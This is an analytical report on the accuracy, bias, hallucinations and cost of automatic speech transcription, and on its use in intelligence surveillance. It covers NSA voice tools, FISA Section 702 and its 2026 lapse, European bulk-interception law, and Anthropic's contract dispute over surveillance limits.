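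One-word answers are even harder to transcribe. *CARB* (2026), a test of short spoken replies, reports error rates of 34% to 68% on them, depending on the system. Giving the software the question as context helped most on these answers, but it may also lead the software to write a likely answer instead of the one spoken. *CARB* counts such "corrections" separately, and buyers of police software might want to do the same.

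Overlapping talk causes whole sentences to disappear from transcripts. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025), which used recordings from a poetry archive, found that when two people talk at once, systems tend to transcribe only one of them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using calls with each side on its own channel. Transcription would probably be less accurate than they reported if a wiretap recorded both sides together.

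### Accents and dialects

For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) had 156 people improvise calls between customers and agents over an internet telephone link, in 14 accents of English. They then transcribed the recordings with 12 free systems. The table compares the word error rates of the most accurate system, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, and the widely used Whisper Large v3 for some of the accents.

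| Accent | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Whisper Large v3 | Average of 12 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 4.7% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| General American | 5.0% | 9.9% | 7.1% |
| African American | 7.2% | 15.3% | 10.1% |
| Indian | 10.3% | 11.9% | 13.9% |
| Scottish | 11.1% | 17.3% | 14.1% |
| Chinese | 10.3% | 20.1% | 14.6% |
| Singaporean | 10.9% | 18.0% | 14.8% |

Even the best system made more than twice as many errors on Scottish speakers as on Australians. The test included only 10 to 16 people per accent, so a few unusual voices could change an accent's error rate by a percentage point or two. Nine of the ten African American speakers were women. Internet calls also carry a wider range of voice frequencies than traditional phone lines do.

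How the software cuts up a recording can matter more than the accent. When people marked the start and end of each utterance by hand, Whisper Large v3 had an average error rate of 10.7%. When the researchers cut the same calls into fixed 30-second pieces, the rate was 42.9%. The Qwen system's error rate hardly changed (7.9% and 7.8%). A defence lawyer can therefore learn little about a transcript's accuracy from the software's name alone.

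In an older study, the best known on race and transcription, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial systems and found error rates for Black Americans roughly double those for white Americans. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so they attributed it mainly to the part of the software that interprets sounds rather than the part that predicts words. In the call-centre test, the average error rate for African American speakers was about 1.4 times that for General American speakers. The smaller ratio doesn't show that the gap has narrowed, because the two tests used different speakers, material and systems.

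*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026), which recounts the 2020 study, examines which features of the dialect cause transcription errors. It compares two features across 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers: the dropped consonant at the end of a word, as when "test" becomes "tes'", and the dropped verb in "she happy". The missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance, while the dropped consonant mostly caused errors in its own word and barely affected the overall rate. When both occurred together, their effects added up. Larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall, but neither feature became consistently less harmful.

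A dropped consonant can carry grammatical information, as in "guessed", where the last sound marks the past tense. Mojarad and Tang also cite earlier work in which "be comin'", which describes a habitual action, was at risk of being transcribed as "became". In a conspiracy case, it can matter a good deal whether a man comes to a house regularly or came once, and an average error rate does not show this kind of mistake.

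*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether bigger systems will remove these gaps, as developers often assume. It covered 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, using eight sets of recordings. The gap between the standard accent and the worst-transcribed one narrowed reliably in only two sets, and in one of those the latest releases widened it again. Comparing against the worst accent in each set makes the gap look as large as possible, and much of the material is read aloud rather than conversational. The systems' instability is more worrying. For English speakers from Uganda whose first language was Nkore, the error rate rose by 65 percentage points between one system and the next one released. An agency that replaces its software could therefore make some people's transcripts far worse even as its average accuracy improves.

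### Other languages, and two at once

Intelligence agencies often want calls in languages that software transcribes much less accurately than English. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) tested three Ghanaian languages, Dagbani, Ewe and Twi, on recordings about young people's health. Systems built for each language had word error rates of 56% to 64%. Google's general-purpose Gemma models had rates of 92% to 141%, so they produced almost nothing usable. Each test used only 50 samples, so these figures are approximate.

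However, the dedicated systems got only about 20% of the letters wrong, so many of the wrong words must have been nearly right. A search that allows for a misspelt letter or two would find some of them.

Arabic poses a related problem, because most systems do best on the formal language of news broadcasts, which people do not use when they call relatives. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation software, notes that the dialects remain much harder. It also cites tests of Whisper on four South Asian languages. In three of them, most failures consisted of text in the wrong alphabet. A reader might still understand such a transcript, but a keyword search in the usual alphabet would miss everything in it.

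Many callers switch languages mid-sentence. A different paper with the same main title, *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), covers speakers who mix English and Yoruba, a Nigerian language. In one Yoruba sentence containing the English word "chalkboard", one system transcribed the word correctly, but five others, including Whisper and Qwen3-ASR, produced errors such as "chopper" and "chopboard". Some systems translated or summarised the Yoruba instead of transcribing it, which is particularly bad for evidence because the transcript then contains fluent English that the speaker never used.

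### Words that nobody said

Whisper and similar systems work partly by predicting likely text, so they may write a fluent sentence even when the audio gives them little information. In an early study, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips of speech by people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these invented passages, 38% were harmful in some way, for example because they described violence. Whisper invented text more often for speakers who paused longer.

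*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) summarises that study and reports newer tests. Whisper Large v3 produced words for 61.9% of clips of an empty room and 97% of clips of music. Telephone calls contain plenty of silence and music, since callers wait on hold and each side's channel is mostly silent while the other person talks. The tests ran the model without a filter to remove silence before transcription. Such a filter helps, and a competent operator would use one.

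Training a transcription system not to write words when nobody is speaking can make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper, tuned for Malay with extra non-speech audio, wrote words on only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for Whisper Large v3. Zolkepli improved both figures by also training on computer-generated speech containing the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best version wrote words on 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases, though it still wrote words on nearly half of the other clips without a voice.

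Some newer systems have the same problem as Whisper. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25% to 29% of files containing only noise.

Tests on silence and noise don't measure how often software invents words during conversation. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check seven systems' transcripts of 3,611 clips from earnings calls. Depending on the system, 21% to 44% of transcripts contained invented or endlessly repeated text. The researchers had picked clips on which the systems disagreed, so the real rate on such calls is much lower. Zolkepli searched 8,000 earnings-call clips for obvious failures only and found them in 0.39%. The rate for ordinary telephone calls is uncertain, but presumably lies between these figures.

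Most inventions in *HALAS* were short and repetitive, and ten phrases accounted for 55% of each system's inventions on average. A block list could catch these, but it could also remove real speech, because the common ones include "yes", "okay" and "thank you". An invented "okay" after a question could read as a suspect's agreement to a plan. Some inventions appeared in transcripts with an error rate of only 6.25%, so a low error rate does not rule them out.

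### Errors in alerts, scores and summaries

A four-minute call has about 800 words at CallHome's pace of about 200 words a minute. Software with a 5% error rate would get about 40 of them wrong. If ten words in the call matter to an investigator, all ten could be among those 40.

Transcription software is particularly likely to get names wrong. In Harrington and colleagues' test, it got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "gurdwara", a Sikh place of worship, once out of three. It transcribed "Barnoldswick", a town, as "battles were considered", and "Gurmukhi", the script used for Punjabi, as "good monkey". Slang causes similar errors because the software tends to choose words that were common in similar sentences in its training data. Criminals' code words are hard to detect because they are often ordinary words, which the software transcribes correctly but a search does not flag.

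Transcription errors can cause a keyword alert to miss a relevant call or flag an irrelevant one. If the transcript has "Brazil" for "Bradford", a search for the city misses the call. Harrington and colleagues also give the example of "gum" transcribed as "gun", which would produce an alert about chewing gum. Ten million four-minute calls contain about eight billion words. If software wrote "gun" by mistake only once in every million words, the agency would get about 8,000 false alerts, on top of any false voice matches.

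Call centres also use sentiment software to rate how angry or pleased a caller is, often from the transcript. If the transcript omits a "not", the rating can be reversed. Slang can have the same effect if the software interprets a phrase like "that's sick" literally. The transcription tests above did not measure sentiment scores, so the size of this effect is unclear. The errors may average out over thousands of calls, but an individual caller can still be wrongly marked as hostile.

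Summaries are more dangerous because they read well. *SAUCE* (2026) followed a real Spanish call from CallHome through transcription, translation and summary. A correct summary said that a man called Carlos had not received assistance. After errors had accumulated, the summary said that Carlos himself had shown a lack of interest, which shifted the blame to him. Other details became vaguer because the language model tended to produce cautious summaries when the text was poor.

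*Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025), which tested conversations in African-accented English, found that a language model's summaries of machine transcripts scored 2 to 5 points lower on average than its summaries of human transcripts when another language model graded them. A cruder measure, which compares the wording of two texts for similar meaning, showed no significant difference, so a vendor that reported only that measure could miss the drop in quality.

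A better language model probably won't repair transcription errors. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found that a single wrong character could change a spoken question, and that several language models lost similar amounts of accuracy, although some were much more accurate to begin with. Warning the models that the transcript might contain errors made little difference or made things worse, since the transcript had already lost the information. Giving a model the audio directly recovered part of it, but the test used synthetic speech, so real calls might behave differently. *CoSE-E* (2026), a test on business speech that mixes languages, counts wrong words and also has language models write questions and answer them from the transcripts, which is a sensible measure for such uses.

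The usual safeguard is a human check, which is weaker than it sounds because people who read a transcript while they listen tend to hear what is written. Harrington and colleagues, who are trained in phonetics, found that they had missed several errors in their first rounds of correction. In a pilot study they cite, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected the wrong place names and pronouns. The software also offered words for 57 of 69 passages that the three linguists could not make out, and a reviewer in a hurry might well accept them. With Justice Transcribe, which the Ministry of Justice in London provides for probation meetings, the officer may review only the summary and not the transcript.

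### Why a poor transcript can be good enough

An intelligence analyst could reply that all this matters for evidence and hardly at all for searching. A search needs to find the call, and the analyst can then play the audio. If the software gets "Bradford" right three times in four, and a caller says it three times, the chance that at least one survives is:

1 − 0.25³ = 98%

Even for "gurdwara", at one in three, the chance is 70%. These figures are too optimistic because they assume independent errors, and software that gets a word wrong because of a man's accent will probably do so again. But the analyst can also search for related words, likely misspellings and the names of other people in the conversation. On English calls with error rates of 10% to 15%, most of the words can still be found.

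I think this reply is right about searching, and it makes the dialect results more awkward.

When the software transcribes a speaker badly, that person's calls are harder to find by keyword, which gives the speaker some accidental protection. If an analyst does find a call, the same errors make the transcript more likely to misquote the speaker. Those errors can be caught only if the agency has kept the audio and somebody listens to it before anyone acts.

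### The cost of transcribing a country

People in the UK made 164 billion minutes of calls in 2025, 149 billion from mobiles and 15 billion from landlines, according to Ofcom's *Communications Market Report 2026* (2026). The cost of transcribing them all is:

cost = call minutes / 60 × price per hour of audio

The calls total about 2.73 billion hours. At an assumed price of $0.10 an hour, transcribing them would cost $273 million. For an average mobile subscription, with 146 minutes of outgoing calls a month, transcription would cost about $3 a year.

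An agency that runs free software on its own machines could pay much less. Srivastav and colleagues measured transcription speeds on a single NVIDIA A100, a processor common in data centres. On long recordings, NVIDIA's Parakeet v3 transcribed about 1,000 hours of audio in an hour, with an average word error rate of 10.7%. At that speed, transcribing the whole country's calls would take 2.73 million processor-hours, or about 312 processors running all year. Whisper Large v3 transcribed only 69 hours of audio in an hour, with an error rate of 11.2%. The costs in the table are based on an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour.

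| Method | Per hour of audio | Per four-minute call | All UK calls in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid service at the assumed price | $0.10 | 0.67 cents | $273 million |
| Whisper Large v3 on own or rented processors | $0.029 | 0.19 cents | $80 million |
| Parakeet v3 on own or rented processors | $0.002 | 0.013 cents | $5.5 million |

The last two rows cover only the processors, not engineers, networks or the equipment that copies the calls. Transcribing each side separately could double the work. Live transcription would also need spare capacity for busy hours, whereas recordings could be transcribed overnight. Even if the true cost were ten times the Parakeet figure, a government could easily afford it. Harrington and colleagues cite an estimate that human transcribers typically need four to ten hours for each hour of speech. Even at four hours, the same job would take about six million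 people working full time.

Storage is not much of an obstacle either. At 8 kilobits a second, a low but workable rate for speech, the audio fills about 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes), while the transcripts need only about 200 terabytes. For a larger market with 200 billion minutes, the paid service would cost $333 million and the audio would fill 12 petabytes. Israel has stored Palestinian calls in bulk on Microsoft's cloud.

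The average court-ordered American wiretap cost $92,963 in 2025, which would pay for transcribing about 14 million four-minute calls at $0.10 an hour. Transcribing all of the UK's calls with Parakeet, at the assumed processor price, would cost about as much as 59 wiretaps. The comparison is inexact because the wiretap figure may include paying people who listen and understand the case. Wiretap costs also vary widely. The most expensive tap reported by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts for 2025 cost $2,806,000 over 90 days. Its figures put the average at $80,730 in 2024 but about $1.7 million in 2023, because of a reported $4.5 billion for one investigation in Suffolk, New York. Even so, a wiretap costs several million times as much as transcribing a call, and no plausible correction would close that gap.

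Access to calls limits mass transcription more than price does. In 2024 people in the UK spent 415 billion minutes on voice and video calls over services such as WhatsApp, Teams and Zoom, according to Ofcom figures in TelecomLead's *Ofcom launches review on regulation of wholesale call markets*. Ordinary calls accounted for 176 billion minutes, less than a third of the combined total. A telephone company can't transcribe a call that its customers' apps have encrypted. American investigators encountered encryption in 525 of the wiretaps reported for 2025 and could not read the messages in 486 of them.

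The other limit is the time analysts have to follow up on flagged calls. If software flagged one in every thousand UK call minutes, analysts would have 164 million minutes to listen to each year. That is 2.7 million hours, or full-time work for about 1,500 people.

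## Intelligence agencies: the NSA's voice tools and the law of bulk interception

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, had more recorded speech than its staff could hear long before transcription became cheap. Thomas Drake, a linguist who worked there until 2008 and became a whistleblower, told The Intercept (2015), an American news site, that "there weren't enough ears." Public knowledge of the agency's solution comes mainly from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013. The Intercept (2015) used them to describe the NSA's transcription software, and The Intercept (2018) covered its speaker recognition. Most of the documents are internal newsletters, memos and minutes from 2004 to 2012.

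### What the leaked documents describe

| Date | Tool | Use described in the documents |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 or earlier | Speaker recognition | Finding and labelling voice messages from a wanted person |
| 2004 | RHINEHART | Searching large amounts of speech for keywords |
| 2006 | VoiceRT | Indexing up to a million audio clips a day, first in Baghdad |
| 2010 | HLT Lite | Finding callers who had disguised their voices |
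| 2013 (planned) | SPIRITFIRE | Faster keyword search and transcription of dialogue |

With RHINEHART, analysts could search for words such as "detonator" in calls as they came in or in months of stored ones. Persian-speaking analysts searched for "negotiations" and "America" and found a call in which an important Iranian target discussed the formation of the new Iraqi government. VoiceRT could also identify speakers and their sex, language and dialect, and by 2010 it could process more than 25 foreign languages.

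The NSA used these tools together in New York in 2007, when President Ahmadinejad of Iran came to the United Nations with a delegation of 143. After obtaining legal authorisation, the agency targeted as many of the delegates' telephones as it could. Its software skipped silences, searched for keywords and picked out the voices of important people, including the foreign minister. Voice searches work best on a small, preselected group like this one.

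GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, used the technology more loosely. It set up a speaker-recognition system for a network of senior figures in the Afghan drug trade. According to minutes from 2008, analysts then ran it "against a whole zip code" to look for more targets, so anyone who made a call in that area became a possible match.

These documents are good evidence that the tools existed and that analysts used them, but weaker evidence of how well the tools worked, because the newsletters mostly celebrate successes. HLT Lite found at least 80 disguised voices in more than a million recordings from Yemen, but that figure does not include the disguised voices it missed or the ordinary voices it flagged. If VoiceRT had compared one target's voice with a million clips a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have produced about 1,000 false alerts daily. One analyst complained in 2006 that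 the new voice tools kept crashing. As late as 2015, a director at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said of transcribing telephone conversations, "we are not very good at that".

The case of Ronald Pelton shows how easily people can exaggerate a surveillance capability. Pelton, a former NSA analyst, telephoned the Soviet embassy in 1980 to arrange a meeting. The FBI recorded the call but could not identify him, and he sold secrets for five more years. In 2006 the NSA matched old recordings of Pelton with each other, and a memo suggested that such technology might have caught him early. The Intercept went further in 2018, claiming that agents would now identify him "within seconds". But the NSA already knew whose voice was on the recordings it matched. To identify an unknown caller in 1980, it would have needed a sample of Pelton's voice on file, and probably samples from thousands of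 other former employees. The same memo described plans to use voice matching to catch spies among the agency's own staff, which would require a similar collection.

### What they leave open

The documents do not show whether the NSA has made voiceprints from ordinary Americans' conversations, or how many of their calls it has transcribed. Timothy Edgar, a former White House adviser on intelligence, was making an informed guess when he told The Intercept in 2018 that voiceprints from Americans' overseas calls were "very conceivable". Experts disagreed more sharply about domestic calls. Andrew Clement, a computer scientist, thought the NSA would treat anything software extracted from a call as metadata, which has less legal protection. Edgar doubted this because the agency would still have to collect the call's content to get the voice.

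Official reports do not resolve the question. In a follow-up article, The Intercept (2015) found no mention of speech recognition in the main public reviews after Snowden's leaks or in an important 2011 surveillance court ruling. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, conducted one of the reviews. Its chairman would not say whether any programme had the capability, explaining that the board could publish only what the intelligence agencies agreed to declassify. The omission therefore isn't evidence that the NSA refrained from using speech recognition on Americans' calls.

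The documents are also more than 14 years old. Transcription technology has since improved and become much cheaper, so the NSA very likely has better tools than it did in 2012. This is an inference, and it does not show whose calls the agency processes.

### When machine processing counts as surveillance

Suppose the NSA copies a call between Chicago and Amman from a cable in the United States on Monday. Software transcribes it on Wednesday, and an analyst reads the transcript on Friday. Would the callers have been under surveillance if nobody had read the transcript?

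Kim Taipale, a policy researcher, argued in the 2015 investigation that having computers flag suspicious calls could be less invasive than having people listen, because people can abuse what they hear. Speaker recognition can also spare bystanders. A 2010 NSA memo praised it for confirming that the speaker was "a Chinese leader and not a guy from the doughnut shop". Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union replied that people fear the consequences of being overheard, whether a person or a computer is listening. Stanley's argument is stronger for a system that acts on its results. A bystander gains some privacy if the software discards his call, but not if the agency keeps it in case his voice becomes interesting later. An agency that can find a target on any telephone also has a reason to record more telephones.

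The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs spying inside the United States for foreign intelligence. Its definition of electronic surveillance depends on the "acquisition" of a communication's contents by a device, and it defines "contents" to include the identity of the parties. The Act doesn't define acquisition, but the natural reading is that it happens when the NSA copies the call.

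For more than 30 years, the rules of the Pentagon, to which the NSA belongs, used the term "collected" for a point later than interception. Under a Department of Defense regulation of December 1982, an agency had collected information only when an employee received it for use. Electronic data counted "only when it has been processed into intelligible form". The regulation applied this test to data already "acquired by electronic means", so it treated acquisition and collection as separate events. The NSA could therefore intercept a conversation without collecting it, as *When Is Intelligence Considered "Collected"?* (Aftergood, 2006) pointed out.

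Under that rule, the Chicago call was probably not "collected" before Wednesday. A lawyer could argue for Monday, because anyone with headphones can understand recorded speech, or for Friday, because no employee received the call for use until then. A transcript is plainly intelligible, so it easily satisfies the first part of the test. But the rule gave an agency no reason to process its recordings promptly. The regulation allowed 90 days to decide whether to keep information about an American, and an agency could argue that this period had not begun for a recording it had not yet processed.

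"Retention" had a narrow meaning too, covering only information that staff could retrieve by a person's name or other identifying data. An unlabelled recording in a large archive might not count as retained, but it would once speaker recognition software tagged it with a name.

The definition could not override FISA, and the regulation required electronic surveillance in the United States to comply with the Act. The definition mattered more for interception abroad, most of which falls under Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, rather than FISA. Much of the NSA's documented use of voice tools was on foreign calls of this kind, for example in Iraq and Afghanistan.

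The Pentagon replaced the rule in August 2016. Information now counts as collected "when it is received", according to Defense One (2016), and the time limit for deciding whether to keep it starts then. The department's announcement, on the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command website, gives the same definition. The Chicago call now counts as collected on Monday, even if software never transcribes it.

One exception in the manual could matter for live speech recognition. It excludes information that "only momentarily passes through a computer system", as quoted in Nextgov's *Privacy Guidebook for Eavesdropping on Americans Draws Flack* (2016). If software checked each passing call for a keyword and immediately discarded those without it, the agency might argue that it never collected the discarded calls, even though a program had analysed every word. The exception is probably best read as covering only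 the ordinary movement of data through equipment, but the quoted words do not limit it to that. Signals intelligence also has more specific rules. *The NSA’s New SIGINT Annex* (2021) describes an addition to the manual, which the agency released with redactions, for NSA work that affects Americans' privacy.

### Section 702, step by step

FISA originally required the government to persuade a judge that each target was probably a foreign power or its agent. The government still uses this procedure, but only for about 600 targets a year. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, under which a court approves a programme of surveillance without approving the individual targets. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) sets out the legal framework. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of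 the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives the official account of how it works.

The process begins when the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification naming a category of foreign intelligence they want, such as terrorism or weapons proliferation. They attach rules for choosing targets, limiting what the agencies keep and share, and searching the results. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, made up of 11 federal judges, reviews the certification and rules and can approve them for up to a year. The court usually hears only the government's side, but in February 2025 it refused a new certification on drug trafficking, then approved one in April.

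The agencies then choose the targets. Each must be a foreigner reasonably believed to be abroad, and the agencies must expect that person to have, receive or communicate the intelligence they want. The NSA or the FBI records its reasons and "tasks" a selector, such as the target's telephone number or email address. Justice Department lawyers review the NSA's decisions afterwards, but no judge has to approve each one. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than the year before.

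Next, the government directs American communications companies to help it obtain the target's communications. A company can challenge a directive in the surveillance court, which can order the company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses.

If a target in Istanbul calls somebody in Ohio, the NSA gets both sides of the conversation. Officials call this incidental collection, because the person in Ohio was not the target. The agencies may keep such communications under their court-approved rules and can search them later without a warrant, including by an American's name, telephone number or email address. A search must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. A 2024 law requires the FBI to have a written justification and, except in emergencies, approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and largely bars it from searching solely for evidence of a crime.

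ODNI says that Section 702 does not permit bulk collection, because the agencies must choose each target individually. By that account, the programme is not bulk interception in the usual sense of collecting communications without first choosing whom to monitor. But a third of a million targets, each with many contacts, can still produce a very large store of calls, and speech software makes that store much more useful.

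The rules restrict how the NSA could use voice software to find new calls. If the man in Istanbul bought a new telephone, software trying to find him by voice would have to listen to other people's calls until it heard him. The requirement to choose a target and a selector first is an obstacle to this. The 2024 law also bans "abouts" collection, the acquisition of communications that mention a target but are not to or from one. Picking out strangers' calls because somebody says the man's name would break that ban. A voice search is harder to classify because the call it looks for is the target's own, so the requirement to choose a selector is probably the stronger barrier.

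The limits are less clear once the calls are in the database. ODNI gives telephone numbers, email addresses and names as examples of search terms, but it does not settle whether a voiceprint counts as one. If a voiceprint does not count, agents might be able to search for an American's voice without the approvals required to search for that person's name, and the search might not appear in the published statistics.

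### Who counts as a provider

Section 702 surveillance depends on companies that the government can compel to help, and the 2024 law widened that group. The group had consisted mainly of telephone companies, email and messaging services, and firms that store or process data for the public. Congress added any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. It exempted dwellings, restaurants, hotels and similar public accommodation, and community facilities.

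The exemptions suggest how wide the definition would otherwise have been. It depends on access to the equipment, so a company need not carry calls or have customers who make them. A data centre that houses other firms' servers seems to fit, as does a vendor that receives a copy of a business's calls to transcribe, although the vendor might already have qualified as a data-processing firm. The government could then seek a target's recordings or transcripts from the vendor as well as from the telephone company. It still needs a foreign target abroad, so the wider definition lets it collect from more places without changing whom it may target. Whether a directive could also make an operator run its own AI on a target's calls is a separate question.

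### The lapse of June 2026

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date, partly to force a new debate. After several short extensions, the House failed to pass another on 11 June 2026, and the authority lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008, as EPIC had predicted in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

Surveillance continued because, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, existing orders and directives remain in force until they expire. Companies must still comply with them and keep their protection from lawsuits. Lawmakers and their aides say that the surveillance court approved a one-year certification in March, though the order was still unpublished in early December. The precedent is from 2008, when the court enforced a directive issued under an earlier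 temporary law that had since expired.

*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection can therefore run until 17 March 2027. If Congress has not acted by then, the government will generally need individual court orders for surveillance that Section 702 used to cover. The government had 606 targets under such orders in 2025, so it could hardly obtain orders for all 349,823 of its Section 702 targets, many of whom would not meet the stricter test. Some collection might move abroad, beyond FISA's reach. In June two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to look for other methods and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap.

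Congress had still not renewed the law in early December. Supporters want to attach an extension to the annual defence bill before the new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both houses, takes office in January. On 18 November negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include one, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, favours renewal and expects "a very different 702" if it is delayed until next year, Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long campaigned for a warrant rule, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

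### The dispute over a warrant

Michigan Public (2026) reported a government figure that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing depends on Section 702. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who warned that losing Section 702 would "increase risk to the Joint Force". In November the heads of national intelligence, the Justice Department and the CIA told Congress that delay would endanger lives at home and abroad.

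If the 60% figure is right, it is a strong reason to keep collecting foreigners' communications. It has little bearing on whether to require a warrant for searching Americans' communications, because that requirement would leave the collection intact. Critics can accept that the programme is valuable and still want a warrant requirement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, goes further and argues that Congress should let the law lapse if it does not include one.

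The government's more relevant argument is that a warrant rule would prevent many searches altogether. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that agents usually search for an American early in an investigation, before they could show a court probable cause. Officials say the rule would therefore make them ignore threat information that they already hold lawfully. It might also give the surveillance court several times as much work, even if most searches qualified for an exception. The FBI used 7,413 search terms for Americans in 2025, while the court issued fewer than 350 traditional orders.

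Supporters of a warrant rule object to early searches without probable cause. An American whose cousin abroad is a target may have done nothing suspicious, yet the FBI can search for the American's calls without asking a judge. Before 2024, outside reviewers had found repeated violations of the search rules and inadequate supervision, which makes the bureau's assurances harder to accept. The number of search terms has fallen by 94% from 119,383 in 2022, which suggests that better controls work. But the FBI still approves its own searches, and the Supreme Court did not accept that kind of self-restraint as sufficient in *Katz*.

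In February 2025 a federal district court sided with the critics. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 report describes the case of a lawful permanent resident whom investigators had searched for in Section 702 data without a warrant. The court held that such a search normally needs one, but it admitted the evidence because the agents had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully. An appeals court had already held that searching the stored data could be a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, so the lawful collection of a call did not automatically justify searching for it. Other courts may find the district court's reasoning on warrants persuasive, but they are not bound by it.

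A search for an unanswered telephone number and a search through transcripts of a year's calls are each a single query, but the second can reveal far more. Speech software therefore strengthens the case for requiring a warrant, though it could also make a warrant rule easier to avoid. A 2006 NSA memo described a planned feature that would use an analyst's past behaviour to predict which intercepts the analyst might want. A modern system could read every transcript in the database and recommend the most interesting ones, including some of Americans' calls, without anyone entering an American's name. A rule that applies only to searches using an American's name or number would not cover these recommendations, so Congress would need to cover any method of picking out an American's communications.

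A warrant rule would also do nothing for most of the people whose calls the NSA collects. The main proposals protect only "U.S. persons", meaning citizens and permanent residents. A student in Jakarta who calls a target would have no more protection from a search than before.

### Bulk interception in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights takes a different approach, which does not depend on citizenship. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), campaign groups and journalists challenged the British system of bulk interception that Snowden's documents had exposed. The court's Grand Chamber divided the process into four stages:

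1. The agency intercepts communications and the data about them, and keeps them for an initial period.
2. Software applies selectors to what the agency has kept.
3. Analysts examine the selected material.
4. The agency keeps and uses the results, and may share them with others.

The court held that the right to private life, in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, applies at every stage of bulk interception. It considered the interference fairly slight when the agency intercepts a communication and immediately discards it, and most serious when an analyst examines a particular person's communications. It held that storing private information is an interference even if the material is coded and only a computer can make it intelligible. This position is close to the opposite of the Pentagon's 1982 rule, which made intelligibility the starting point.

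For the Chicago call, the right would apply from Monday and the safeguards would have to become stronger by Friday. This scheme has no separate stage for transcription, which would most naturally belong to the second stage when software uses the text to select calls. But transcribing every call makes the whole archive searchable before anybody has chosen a selector, which is a good reason to require strong safeguards earlier.

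The court allowed bulk interception, accepting that states may need it against serious threats, but required "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the outset, the agency must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, and independent bodies must supervise it and review it afterwards. Britain had failed because a minister approved the warrants, the applications did not specify the categories of selectors, and selectors linked to identifiable people lacked prior internal authorisation. Parliament had already replaced the law in 2016 and given judicial commissioners a role in approving warrants.

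By this standard, Section 702 does quite well at the first step, because judges approve the certification. The European ruling asks for less than American reformers do at the search stage, because it requires prior internal authorisation, but not a judge's approval, for selectors linked to an individual. Its safeguards have the advantage of covering the entire process and protecting foreigners too, but proportionality is assessed largely in secret, and often by the agency that wants the material.

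### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

A contract dispute in 2026 tested whether an AI company could set stricter limits than the law. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Defense Department on terms that prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused in February. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department moved to label it a supply-chain risk, which could also cut it off from military contractors. Anthropic sued in March.

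The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it described as illegal. Anthropic's restriction could still have limited the department, because "mass surveillance" is not a category in FISA, and some practices that critics would call by that name are lawful or arguably so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the example of buying records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and argued that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The civil liberties groups that want a warrant rule for Section 702 have asked Congress to stop such purchases, so they evidently do not think current law does.

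Anthropic said it supported lawful foreign intelligence work, and Amodei's example did not involve telephone calls, so the company's restriction would probably have allowed the NSA to transcribe a foreign target's calls, including the ones to Ohio. It would have been much harder to decide whether the restriction covered using the same model to search everything the agency had incidentally collected on Americans. That might be both a lawful search of foreign intelligence, as the government could argue, and mass domestic surveillance, as Anthropic could argue.

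OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the department, had the same difficulty with wording. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March that the contract would bar intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, and that the NSA could not use them without a further agreement. The word "intentional" is open to dispute because officials describe the collection of an American's call with a foreign target as "incidental".

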